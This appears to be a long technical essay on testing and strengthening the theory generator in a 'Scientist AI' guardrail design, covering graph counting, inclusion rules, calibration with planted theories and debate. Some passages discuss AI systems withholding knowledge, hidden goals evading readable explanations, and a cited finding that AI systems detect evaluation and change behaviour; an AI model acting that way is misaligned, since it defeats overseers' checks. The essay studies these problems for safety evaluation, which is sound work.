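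a(n) = Σ (−1)^(k+1) · C(n, k) · 2^(k(n−k)) · a(n − k), for k from 1 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes from n, and a(0) is 1. There is one graph with one node and three with two nodes. For three nodes, the formula gives 3 · 4 · 3 − 3 · 4 · 1 + 1 = 25. The table shows how quickly the number grows and how long a computer that scores a million graphs per second would take to score them all.

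| Nodes | Directed acyclic graphs | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29,281 | 0.03 seconds |
| 7 | 1.1 billion | 19 minutes |
| 8 | 780 billion | 9 days |
| 9 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 38 years |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 132,000 years |

With five variables, a system can score every graph, so the generator has no influence over which ones get scored. With ten, it needs a method that avoids going through the graphs one by one. Such methods can handle somewhat larger problems, but they also become impractical as variables are added. Something then has to choose which graphs to consider, so the generator again influences which ones get scored.

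Even a complete search covers only the variables someone put into it. If the operator of the dam chose rainfall, gauge error, the state of the drain, seepage and leaks, none of the 29,281 possible graphs would include internal erosion. The operator has still made progress, because a dam engineer can review a list of five variables much more easily than the tendencies of a theory generator.

Formal languages can also guarantee that an explanation produced the answer. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues that translates a question into a computer program and runs it. Anyone can check that the answer follows from the program. The translation works for structured problems but isn't feasible for many open-ended ones. LawZero wants theories about any subject in ordinary language, so most of them would fall outside a grammar small enough to search.

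### An inclusion rule for claims that people make

The 2026 design has one important inclusion rule, Requirement 4.6. When a query involves a record of someone asserting a claim x, the Explainer must include the truth of x itself among its latent statements, though it may add others.

Bengio and colleagues introduced the rule mainly to improve training. Requirement 4.6 makes the Predictor also estimate whether each claim is true, so that it doesn't merely imitate what people say. This applies even in fields where the data contain few directly established facts. A claim's truth can then help explain many separate records. For example, if a drug works, that fact can account for reports from doctors, patients and laboratories.

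In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes this as forcing the model to commit to whether a claim was true, as well as whether someone made it. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has learned.

The rule could have helped at the reactor. Suppose a technician wrote in the maintenance log that a cooling pipe was partly blocked, and a question about the reactor includes that entry. The Explainer must now list the blocked pipe, however rarely it would have proposed one by itself. If the Predictor gave the blockage a 20% chance before reading the log, and would expect such an entry 70% of the time if the pipe was blocked and 5% of the time if it wasn't, the updated probability is:

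(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.14 ÷ 0.18 = 0.78

The rule also applies to denials and unpopular claims. If an inspector writes that the dam has no internal erosion, the Predictor has to estimate how likely that is to be true, and therefore how likely erosion is. The Explainer can't omit a flat-Earth society's claim just because few people believe it, though the Predictor may give the claim almost no probability.

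But the rule applies only to claims that the query involves. If a question includes the thermometer's readings, which are direct measurements, but no log entry, the Explainer doesn't have to list the blocked pipe under Requirement 4.6. This is true even if the technician's entry is elsewhere in the training data, where it could still influence the Predictor's estimates.

The rule also doesn't require the Explainer to list rivals to a claim. If the technician had written that the thermometer was faulty, the Explainer would have to list the faulty thermometer but could leave out the pipe. Its list would then reflect what people at the plant had chosen to write down, which is one way generators inherit omissions.

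The inclusion rule also can't require a theory that nobody has stated. In the nineteenth century, the rule would have added a supposed planet, Vulcan, to the list of explanations for Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had written that the planet existed. It couldn't have added general relativity, which Einstein had yet to propose. Independent proposers could add further theories. Designers could also write broader inclusion rules, such as one that requires every hazard in a dam-safety manual, but a manual contains only the hazards its writers thought of.

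Putting the right words on the list helps only if the Predictor uses them with their ordinary meanings. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of latent statements would drift. Bengio and colleagues argue that drift is unlikely because the same words must fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory claims, and a private meaning would usually fit these worse than the ordinary one. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they state a fact or report that someone claimed it.

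### Theories that the format excludes

Some omissions come from the required format, because not every theory has a short, readable statement. For example, a rule might use 20 yes-or-no readings to predict whether a machine will fail. The readings have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations, and a rule can predict failure or no failure for each one. That makes 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules, a number with over 315,000 digits. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are only 10²⁰⁰ possible 50-word statements, so almost none of the rules can be stated in 50 words.

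Most of those rules are no loss because they follow no pattern, and a prior that favors simple theories would rightly give each one very little weight. Omitting rules that are regular but depend on many small details is more serious.

Suppose 1,000 vibration readings each raise the log-odds that a machine will fail by 0.01. Together they raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If a readable theory has room for only ten of the readings, it raises the log-odds by 0.1, which multiplies the odds by about 1.1. If the odds of failure start at 1 to 1,000, a rule that uses all the readings gives a 96% chance of failure, while the readable theory gives about 0.1%.

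Bengio and colleagues don't formally exclude the full rule, because they allow theories written in code of any length. A program listing all 1,000 numbers would be explicit, and a computer could check it, but a person reading it would learn little about what was wrong with the machine. A designer has to either exclude such programs or give up some of the benefit of readability.

A preference for short theories is less drastic than a ban on long ones, because enough data can overcome a low prior probability but can't help a theory that the format doesn't allow. At eight bits per number, the program would need about 8,000 bits, so under the standard prior it would start with an extremely low probability. But if it predicted each observation half a bit better than its rivals, 16,000 observations would make up the difference.

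The Predictor might still learn the pattern and use it when it answers without the Explainer. That could recover the lost accuracy, but the manager would get a warning without an explanation, and the prediction would bypass the readable statements meant to expose hidden goals. I can't see a format that fully avoids this trade-off.

### Withholding knowledge without lying

Bengio accepts in his talk that such a system may not report everything it knows, but he argues that it won't lie when it gives a confident answer. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown" and is trained on statements whose truth is certain. With enough data and computation, its confident answers should become reliable. An "unknown" is hard to interpret, because the Predictor might give that answer even when it could have worked out the truth, for instance if it has learned to report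 only what people could deduce.

Future harm doesn't fit this scheme directly, because nobody can deduce with certainty whether an accident will happen. Bengio instead proposes asking about its probability. "The posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is a mathematical claim, and the data and the prior determine whether it is true. A guardrail can then allow an action only if the system is confident that the probability of harm is below the threshold, and refuse if the answer is "unknown". This would be enough for a guardrail even if the system's answers left out some of its knowledge.

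In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define the idea precisely and call it epistemic caution. With a tolerance of 0.1, the system fails if it gives a probability below 5% when the ideal posterior gives more than 10%, or a probability above 95% when the posterior gives less than 90%. They prove that such failures become rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that the system's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people will ask. Since a failure requires an error of more than five percentage points, the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. The proof therefore assumes the hard part, which includes finding the theories that matter.

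Until the answers converge, omitting a hypothesis can cause this kind of failure even without intent to deceive, as it did at the reactor, where the blocked-pipe hypothesis was missing.

Withholding is also more dangerous in a generator than in a classifier. When the manager asks whether the pipe is blocked, an answer of "unknown" gives her a reason to stop the run. But if she asks about overheating and the Explainer never mentions the pipe, she may get a confident 1% instead of an "unknown". A real Predictor may not carry its uncertainty about the pipe over to its answer about overheating, as a perfectly coherent one would.

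They also acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The network's internal representations could contain beliefs that no statement expresses, and their definition of epistemic caution doesn't count this as a failure. They argue that a hidden goal would still have to appear either in the written explanations or in a coordinated pattern of wrong predictions, which training penalises.

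That reply addresses knowledge hidden to serve a goal, but knowledge can also stay hidden because it has no readable form. In the case of the rule with 1,000 vibration readings, a network could have learned that the machine was very likely to fail, while the explanation it could put into words gave the chance as 0.1%.

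## Testing a generator for missing theories

A list of theories doesn't show what it leaves out, so an assessor needs cases where she already knows the right theory. She can create one by choosing a theory and simulating the data it would produce. She then gives the generator only the data. If the generator's list doesn't include the theory she chose, she has found an omission.

### Planting theories

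The test has five steps:

1. Draw a theory at random from the prior, so that common theories come up often and rare ones seldom.
2. Simulate data from that theory.
3. Run the generator on the data as in normal use, with the same number of draws and the same stopping rule.
4. Record whether the planted theory is on the list, how often the generator proposed it, and how much the final answer changes when the scorer includes it.
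5. Repeat with many planted theories.

Suppose the assessor simulates 1,000 reactors using the priors from the reactor example. About 800 have a faulty thermometer, and 80 of those show spikes on the full-load days. The other 200 have a blocked pipe, and 120 of those show the same spikes. The generator receives identical data from the 200 reactors with spikes. Since 120 of them have a blocked pipe, the posterior probability of a blocked pipe is 60%.

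To plant a theory, one draws it from the prior and then draws data from it. The planted theory is always an exact sample from the posterior given those data, even if nobody can calculate that posterior. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) explain in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* that this is because drawing the data first, and then a theory from the posterior, would produce each pair of theory and data with the same probability.

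The omitted mass m is the chance that a theory drawn from the full posterior lies outside the proposed set, so the share of planted theories missing from the generator's lists estimates m, averaged over the simulated data. For example, a generator that proposed only the faulty thermometer would miss the planted theory in 120 of the 200 reactors with spikes, which gives the correct m of 0.6.

Someone has to decide whether a proposed theory matches the planted one. A standard that is too loose would hide omissions, just as merging theories too readily does.

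A single planted case shows very little about whether a generator works. Suppose a simulated reactor has a faulty thermometer that happens to spike on the full-load days. An accurate generator will propose the blocked pipe more often than the true cause, while a broken generator that can propose only thermometer faults will get this case right. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) shows the same problem in a simple statistical model, where one simulated case can make faulty code look better than correct code. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) states that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only when averaged over the prior, not for any single true value.

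### Simulation-based calibration

A generator may also propose a theory too rarely rather than never. Simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues introduced, can detect this. If a generator draws theories from the exact posterior, the planted theory and the proposed ones come from the same distribution, so no statistic should distinguish them.

For each simulated case, the assessor takes L proposals and calculates one number, such as the predicted chance of an accident, for each proposed theory and the planted one. The planted theory's rank is the number of proposals with a lower value, from 0 to L, with ties broken at random. Talts and colleagues prove that every rank is equally likely if the proposals are exact posterior samples, so a histogram of the ranks over many cases should then be flat.

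Too many ranks at both ends of the histogram mean the proposals are too alike, and too many in the middle mean they are too varied. If the generator leaves out alarming theories, its proposals predict too little risk, so the planted theory ranks high too often.

Suppose a generator never proposes the most alarming theories, which hold 10% of the posterior, and the assessor takes nine proposals per case. If nothing were omitted, the planted theory would have the top rank in 10% of cases. With the omission, it has the top rank whenever it is one of the omitted theories (10% of cases) and in a tenth of the remaining cases (another 9%), for a total of 19%. In 1,000 cases, the assessor would see about 190 top ranks instead of 100.

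Small omissions are much harder to detect. If the omitted theories hold 0.1% of the posterior, the top rank's share rises only from 10% to 10.09%, and that excess would reach two standard errors only after about 440,000 cases. With 999 proposals per case, 4,000 cases would be enough, but the generator would still have to make about four million proposals.

The test can also miss large errors. A generator that ignored the data and drew its theories from the prior would produce a flat histogram for predicted risk. In the reactor simulation, blocked pipes would make up 20% of its proposals, the same share as among the planted theories. The assessor would catch the error by looking only at the reactors with spikes, where blocked pipes make up 60% of the planted theories but only 20% of the proposals. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the choice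 of quantity determines which errors the method can detect. It also notes that the method works for any approximation to Bayesian inference and cites published uses with neural networks.

### Bounding the total weight from both sides

With simulated data, one can also use planted theories to estimate Z, the sum of prior times likelihood over all theories, without first finding the theories the generator omitted.

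As before, R(t) is a theory's prior times its likelihood, and q(t) is how often the generator proposes it. If the generator matches the posterior, ln[R(t) ÷ q(t)] equals ln Z for every theory. Otherwise, its average depends on which theories one averages over:

average over the generator's proposals = ln Z − (reverse divergence)

average over planted theories = ln Z + (forward divergence)

Both divergences are at least zero, so the first average is a lower bound on ln Z and the second an upper bound. For the reactor with spikes, Z is 0.20 and ln Z is −1.61:

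| How often the generator proposes the blocked pipe | Average over proposals | Average over planted theories |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| 10% | −2.16 | −0.86 |
| 0.1% | −2.52 | 1.86 |
| Never | −2.53 | infinite |

An assessor without planted theories would have only the middle column, which stays near −2.5 in the last two rows, and could not tell from it that the value should be −1.61. Grosse and colleagues explain that an upper bound is harder to get than a lower bound because it requires showing that there are no other good theories, rather than just finding some.

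When theories are complicated, these simple averages can be far apart even for a reasonable generator. Bidirectional Monte Carlo, which Grosse and colleagues propose, narrows the gap by working in small steps. One run starts with a theory drawn from the prior and gradually increases the weight of the data, changing the theory at random as it goes. The other starts with the planted theory and gradually removes the data. With enough steps, the two estimates converge. The chance that the lower estimate exceeds the true value by more than b nats is below e⁻ᵇ, so it overshoots by more than 3 nats less than 5% of the time. The same limit applies to the chance that the upper estimate falls more than b nats below the true value.

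Grosse and colleagues treat the answer as known once the two estimates agree to within about one nat. That is accurate enough for comparing statistical models, but omitting 10% of the posterior changes ln Z by only 0.105 nats. The method can therefore detect that a generator has missed most of the posterior, but it would need much greater precision to detect the omission of a theory like internal erosion.

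*On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026) applies both averages to GFlowNets. It warns that the lower bound can stay high when a network misses whole groups of good solutions, because the network rarely samples them, and that the upper bound penalises such gaps. For Sudoku puzzles, where exact samples weren't available, it uses altered versions of a reference solution instead. The resulting figure is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, and it covers only completions close to the reference.

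### Sorting the results by class

If an assessor plants 299 theories and the generator finds them all, she can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. A generator with a miss rate of 1% would find all 299 with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. For other small rates, the number of planted theories needed is about 3 divided by the rate.

This applies to the average over all the planted cases. Suppose one class of theories makes up 0.1% of cases and the generator always misses it. The generator would pass the test of 299 cases about 74% of the time, and the assessor would need about 3,000 unsorted cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. If she deliberately planted theories from that class, the first one would reveal the problem.

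A tester should divide the theories into classes, plant enough in each to estimate its miss rate, and report the rate for each class. She can then calculate the overall miss rate by weighting each class's rate by that class's share of the prior probability.

| What the assessor wants to establish with 95% confidence | Planted cases needed |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 3.6%, as the approval of the dam plan required | 82, with no misses |
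| Miss rate below 1% | 299, with no misses |
| Miss rate below 1%, allowing one miss | 473 |
| Miss rate below 1% in each of 20 classes, taken separately | 5,980, with no misses |
| Miss rate below 1% in all 20 classes at once | 11,940, with no misses |
| Miss rate below one in a million | About 3 million, with no misses |

Theories can be classed by mechanism, complexity, or how often people write about them. At least one division should separate theories that predict harm from those that don't, because selective omission would appear as a difference between the two groups. The change in the answer from step 4 also helps, because it shows whether an omission made the guardrail more cautious or more permissive.

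Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *HypoSpace* that an average recovery rate can conceal a whole class of hypotheses that a generator misses. They gave language models problems small enough for a program to list every valid hypothesis. The models had to propose causal graphs that fit the results of experiments, block structures that fit a view from above, or logical formulas that fit genetic data. On the genetic problems used to compare classes of formulas, GPT-5 recovered 38.5% of all valid hypotheses and 61.2% of those with up to three operators. None of the seven models found any of the more complex formulas.

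When Chen and colleagues asked for formulas of each complexity in turn, Grok-4 found 17.2% of the complex ones and GPT-5 found 3.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still found none. Simply asking for more didn't help. On the hard genetic problems, tripling the number of proposals changed recovery by −9.9, −1.4 and +1.8 percentage points for the three models they tested.

On larger problems, with 160 valid causal graphs or 125 valid block structures, every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 was valid, but the models recovered only 58% to 79% of the valid hypotheses. Some of that shortfall comes from ordinary repetition, since 160 uniform random draws from 160 graphs would find only 63% of them on average. However, the models were given their earlier proposals, so they had a chance to avoid repeats.

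These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Recovery also differs from omitted mass because it counts all valid hypotheses equally. A prior that favours short theories would give the complex formulas less weight, so the omitted mass m might be small even if the generator missed all of them.

Researchers have made similar comparisons for GFlowNets on small problems. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) compared a GFlowNet with 100,000 samples from the true distribution over which parts of a neural network to switch off. The GFlowNet matched closely, with small but statistically significant differences, and used about 1% of the computation of exact inference. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) scores a GFlowNet-trained generator by the share of a complete list of correct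 answers that it finds. Both comparisons require knowing the full answer, so planting is more useful for large spaces of theories.

### Why the usual diagnostics look healthy

Most checks on a sampling method use only the samples it produced. Suppose a theory holds 20% of the posterior, but the generator proposes it once in 10,000 draws and proposes everything else in the right proportions. In 1,000 draws, the theory appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%.

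A common check, the effective sample size, can reveal the problem only after the generator has proposed the missing theory. Each draw gets a weight w, its posterior probability divided by the frequency with which the generator proposes it. The effective sample size is (Σw)² ÷ Σw², roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative. In the 90.5% of runs where the theory doesn't appear, every weight is the same and the effective sample size is 1,000 out of 1,000, the maximum. If the theory appears once, its weight is 2,000, compared with 0.8 for each other draw, and the effective sample size falls to about 2.

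*Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) reports this failure in trained neural samplers. On one test problem, two of the training methods found only two of the low-energy regions and covered about half of the target distribution, although their effective sample size was above 97% of the maximum. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) warns that a GFlowNet's training loss can look converged while good regions remain undiscovered.

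*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows how many draws are needed when an estimate reweights draws from one distribution to match another. Under conditions that often hold, the number is roughly e to the power of the forward divergence between the two distributions. Suppose a theory has 100 independent yes-or-no details, and that for each one the posterior gives "yes" a 70% probability while the generator proposes it 50% of the time. The divergence is 8.2 nats, so about 3,700 draws are needed. With 1,000 such details, the number rises above 10³⁵. Small errors in how often a generator proposes each detail can therefore add up until it almost never produces a typical good theory.

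The rule assumes that the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average, but a single neglected theory makes that false. For the theory with 20% of the posterior, the divergence is only 1.34 nats, so the rule suggests four draws. The full theorem from Chatterjee and Diaconis allows for such cases, and it guarantees an average error below five percentage points in an estimated probability after about a million draws. With fewer draws, it guarantees little.

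They acknowledge that an assessor can't calculate either figure without knowing the posterior. They also prove that a popular substitute, estimating the variance from the draws, is flawed because it can indicate success after a number of draws that doesn't depend on the problem. They propose checking whether the largest weight is a small share of the total, but they give an example where this check fails. The sampler chooses evenly among N points, but one point holds half the target's probability. With a million points, 10,000 draws would include that point only 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases, the largest weight would be 0.01% of the total, so the sample would pass the check.

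Estimating a small probability of harm requires a generator that covers the theories that predict the harm. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates and refines the part of the theorem that applies to rare events, where the relevant divergence is from the target distribution restricted to the event. In the dam example, internal erosion holds 10% of the posterior but accounts for 56% of the risk of a serious leak, so a generator that omits it could cover most of the posterior and still miss more than half of the risk.

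Good–Turing estimation estimates the probability that a generator's next proposal will be new, which can be small even when a missing theory is probable. It divides the number of theories seen exactly once by the total number of draws. If ten theories appear exactly once in 1,000 draws, the estimate is 1%. The neglected theory contributes only 0.01% to the chance of a new proposal, despite holding 20% of the posterior. The method assumes that draws come from the distribution one cares about, which would be more reasonable for past accidents. If six of 200 investigated dam failures each had a cause that occurred only once, the chance that the next failure will have a new cause is about 3%, provided that dams and their surroundings haven't changed much.

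### Comparing the lists of two generators

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. An assessor can treat two generators' lists in the same way. Suppose generator A finds 40 theories, B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. B found half of A's theories. If B finds half of all theories, there must be 60 of them:

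estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different theories, so the estimate suggests that ten are missing.

This assumes that a theory's being on A's list makes it no more likely to be on B's. Suppose there are really 80 theories, 32 easy and 48 hard:

| | Number | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy theories | 32 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
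| Hard theories | 48 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| All theories | 80 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Within each group, the two generators find theories independently. The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is still 60, but 30 theories are missing instead of ten. If there were 40 more theories that neither generator could ever find, the true total would be 120, but the counts wouldn't change and the estimate would still be 60.

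Such shared blind spots are likely. *Mixture of GFlowNets* observes that policies trained on the same reward can settle on the same regions even if they start from different random weights. Grosse and colleagues mention a report that seemingly very different algorithms can agree closely, and with high confidence, on an answer far from the truth. If two generators instead specialise in different kinds of theory, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high.

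The result is also only a count of theories, so it doesn't measure their posterior weight or describe their predictions. It is most useful as a warning that neither list is close to complete, which follows when two generators' lists barely overlap. A large overlap could mean either that the lists are nearly complete or that both generators miss the same theories.

### Varying the latent statements

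In the 2026 Scientist AI design, the assessor should also test whether the Predictor's answer depends on which latent statements the Explainer chooses, because a coherent Predictor would give the same answer whichever statements it used. She asks the same question with the Explainer's usual statements, with statements written by other people, and with none. She then records the lowest and highest answers and whether the guardrail's threshold lies between them.

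For the water company's change of disinfectant, the answers ranged from 0.03 using the statement about the season to 0.185 using the one about pipes. This spread of 0.155 includes the threshold of 0.05, so the choice of statement can change the decision. Over many questions, the most useful single figure is probably the share of decisions that change in this way.

Some spread can come from sampling. If the system draws truth values at random, the answer calculated using the statement about pipes has a standard error of about 0.065 with ten draws and 0.02 with 100. A spread of 0.155 could therefore be due to sampling alone with ten draws, but clearly not with 100.

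Bengio and colleagues suggest related checks, such as whether the Predictor's answers stay the same when questions are paraphrased or translated, and whether they respect contradictions and entailments. The assessor could run these checks at the same time.

Planted cases can also show which answer is best. The assessor could simulate many cities that switch disinfectants and count how many reach dangerous lead levels. If 18% of the simulated cities that match the question's description reach those levels, the answer reached by considering the pipes was the better one. The simulation would also expose a Predictor that gives the same wrong answer whichever statement it reasons through.

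### How well planted cases represent real ones

The assessor can plant only theories that her source contains. If she takes them from a language model, and the generator is built on a similar model, the test will miss the same theories as the generator. A model that gave the blocked pipe a prior of 0.002 would plant it in about two of every 1,000 cases. She needs a separate source, such as accident records or a formal grammar.

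A formal grammar has the opposite problem. The random short programs it generates could include theories that no engineer would think of, but most would be meaningless, and their data would look nothing like a reactor's. Grosse and colleagues say that results on simulated data give a rough indication of accuracy on real data, but no rigorous guarantee. Talts and colleagues say that calibration can't show that a model is rich enough to contain the truth.

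Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, check whether the inference works given the observed data by simulating from the posterior instead of the prior. For the dam, the planted cases would then resemble this dam and its seepage. But if the generator supplied that posterior and had left out internal erosion, none of the planted cases would involve erosion, and the generator could still pass. The assessor would have to add erosion cases herself.

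Testing a generator on past cases that engineers have solved avoids the artificiality of simulation, but a language model may have read the solutions during training. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, so even a realistic test may not show how a generator behaves in normal use.

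## Adding other sources of theories

If testing shows that a generator misses theories, designers can add other sources of theories. They don't need to change the scorer, because a correct score doesn't depend on where a theory came from. A new source helps to the extent that it finds theories the generator misses.

### Published theories

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested giving the Scientist AI every existing human scientific theory as a hypothesis to score. This would ensure that the system doesn't leave out a theory scientists have already proposed, though it wouldn't guarantee that the system finds better ones.

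This kind of seeding is broader than the 2026 inclusion rule, which adds only the claims that a query involves. Dam engineers have written extensively about internal erosion, so seeding would put it on the operator's list even if the question never mentioned it. Seeding also doesn't commit the system to the scientific consensus. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues treat a published theory as a record that someone proposed it, and competing theories share the posterior probability according to how well they fit direct evidence.

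Scientists have published far more theories than a system can average over for each question, so something must pick the relevant ones. If the generator picks them, it can leave out internal erosion a second time. A fixed rule, such as retrieving every failure mechanism indexed under "earth dams", would avoid this but would produce a longer list.

Published theories also tend to be general. A textbook may explain that cooling pipes can become blocked, but the reactor's manager needs the theory that a pipe in her reactor is partly blocked, with a prior for her plant and a likelihood for her two spikes. Something has to make the general theory specific to her case, and doing this poorly can make a good theory fit the evidence badly.

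Even perfect seeding can't add unpublished theories. Suppose a generator's list omits 20% of the posterior, with 15 percentage points in published theories and 5 in unpublished ones. Seeding would cut the omitted mass to 5%. In the dam example, where the guardrail's threshold is 5% and its estimate is 1.4%, approval is guaranteed to be correct only if the omitted mass is below about 3.6%, so seeding alone would not be enough.

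### Several generators

Suppose each of three generators misses a strong theory 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time.

Now suppose that 15 of those 20 points come from a shared blind spot, perhaps theories that rarely appear in the generators' common training text. Among the 85% of theories outside the blind spot, each generator independently misses 0.05 ÷ 0.85 = 5.9%. The chance that all three miss a theory is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³, or about 15%.

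| Number of generators | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 15.0% |

With the shared blind spot, generators after the second find almost no theories that the first two missed. Adding an engineer who thinks of only half the theories would help more than adding eight more generators, provided that her misses are independent of theirs. She would cut the first two generators' miss rate from 15.3% to about 7.6%. The 25 language models mostly compared time to a river, which suggests that models can share strong habits, although nobody has measured this in the same way for scientific theories.

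An assessor can check for a shared blind spot by planting theories. If she plants 500, generator A will miss about 100. Generator B should also miss about 20 of those 100 if the misses are independent, but about 76 if the two generators share the blind spot. She can't make this comparison with capture–recapture, because it counts only the theories that at least one generator found.

The system should keep every theory that any generator proposes, not just those that most of them propose. If the three generators miss theories independently, at least two of them miss a given theory 10.4% of the time, while all three miss it 0.8% of the time. A majority vote would therefore lose the theory 13 times as often as a combined list. The combined list will contain more bad theories, but correct scoring gives those little weight.

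The generators should also write their lists before seeing one another's. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of language models discuss a question before answering. When the panel's members were alike, a minority that started with the right answer switched more often than a minority that started with the wrong one, even when the minority with the right answer was more confident. In mixed panels, minorities that started with the wrong answer switched more often. The panels were judging answers rather than proposing theories, but if only one generator has thought of the blocked pipe, it could plausibly drop that theory in the same way.

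### What a verifier can confirm

Fornasiere and colleagues defend their untrusted generator by comparing it to the prover in a proof system, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can use a powerful prover's advice without trusting it. The comparison works well for some claims. If the prover claims that 8,051 isn't prime, it can give the verifier the factors 83 and 97 to multiply. The verifier can check this evidence, which computer scientists call a witness, without knowing how the prover found it.

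One such claim is that some theory explains the spikes better than a faulty thermometer does. If the generator proposes the blocked pipe, the scorer calculates its product as 0.12. This is higher than the faulty thermometer's 0.08, so the claim is true.

It is harder to verify that no theory explains the spikes better than those on the list. One better theory would refute this claim, but confirming it requires ruling out every theory the verifier hasn't seen. Most complexity theorists believe that claims of this form don't have short proofs in general.

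Claims about the chance of overheating are different again, because they depend on sums over all the theories. Scoring the theories on a list gives a lower limit on the total weight of all theories, but no upper limit.

A proof system is sound if a dishonest prover can hardly ever get the verifier to accept a false claim. By that standard, a generator paired with a good scorer may be sound for claims about individual theories, but it isn't sound for the claim that the full posterior gives a 1% chance of overheating, which no check of the thermometer theory can verify.

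### Sums that a verifier can check

In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992), Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed how to verify some enormous sums without adding up their terms, using a method now known as the sum-check protocol.

Take the formula f(x, y) = 2xy + 3x + y + 1, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 1, 2, 4 and 7, so the sum is 14. A prover can convince a verifier of this as follows:

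1. The prover adds up the terms over y only, which leaves a formula in x, and sends it: g(x) = 8x + 3.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 11 = 14.
3. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 43. The prover must now show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 43.
4. The prover sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 11y + 16. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 16 + 27 = 43.
5. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 2, calculates h(2) = 38, and compares this with f(5, 2), which it works out from the original formula. That is also 38, so the verifier accepts.

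If the prover had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a false line in the first step, such as 8x + 2, because the true one adds up to 14. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so they almost certainly differ at a value the verifier picks at random from a large range. At x = 5, the false line gives 42 instead of 43, so the prover has to defend another false total. A false claim almost always remains at the last step, where the verifier calculates the value itself.

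Four terms are easy to add up directly, but the protocol also works for 100 variables, where the sum has over 10³⁰ terms. The verifier then needs only 100 rounds and one calculation with the original formula. If the verifier picks from a billion values and every formula the prover sends is a straight line, the verifier accepts a false total with a probability of at most one in ten million.

The protocol relies on a formula that still makes sense when x is 5, even though the sum uses only 0 and 1. Addition and multiplication provide such a formula, but for theories written in English, nobody knows a simple polynomial that takes a theory's wording and returns its prior times its likelihood. It is also unclear what "five" would mean for a detail such as whether the pipe is blocked. The terms must form a fixed set that both sides know in advance, whereas the Scientist AI's theories can be of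 any length. The prover also still has to find the correct total, and the protocol doesn't reduce the computation this takes.

Sum-check could be useful inside a single theory. If a causal model has a fixed list of yes-or-no variables, and each variable's probability depends on only a few others, the model's overall probability formula is a polynomial that sum-check can handle. A verifier could then check a sum over every combination of values of 100 unobserved variables. This would catch a prover that left some combinations out of the sum, but not a designer who left internal erosion off the list of variables.

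### Rewarding an opponent for naming an omission

In *AI safety via debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. Debate could also be used to check a list of theories. The generator would claim that its list is complete, and the opponent would win by naming a missing theory that belongs on it. Although no example can prove the list complete, one such theory would disprove it, so the scorer would only have to score the theory the opponent names.

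The reward could be the logarithm of the ratio of the new total weight to the old. At the reactor, an opponent would earn 0.916 nats for naming the blocked pipe and almost nothing for the solar-storm story. But like the training penalty for omissions, this reward doesn't depend on what a theory predicts. At the dam, an opponent would therefore earn less for naming internal erosion than for naming the clogged drain, even though adding erosion changes the estimated risk more.

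Rewarding the opponent for the change in the estimated risk would correct this. The system would have to merge duplicate theories first, or the opponent could earn a reward by rewording the heavy-rain theory eight times.

Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle a much larger class of problems than by checking one prover's witness. The class includes claims that something doesn't exist. A perfect opponent would find any missing theory, so its failure to name one would prove the list complete. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real opponent has. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) makes the same assumption in calculating how many human judgements a debate needs, and lists experiments with language models as an open problem.

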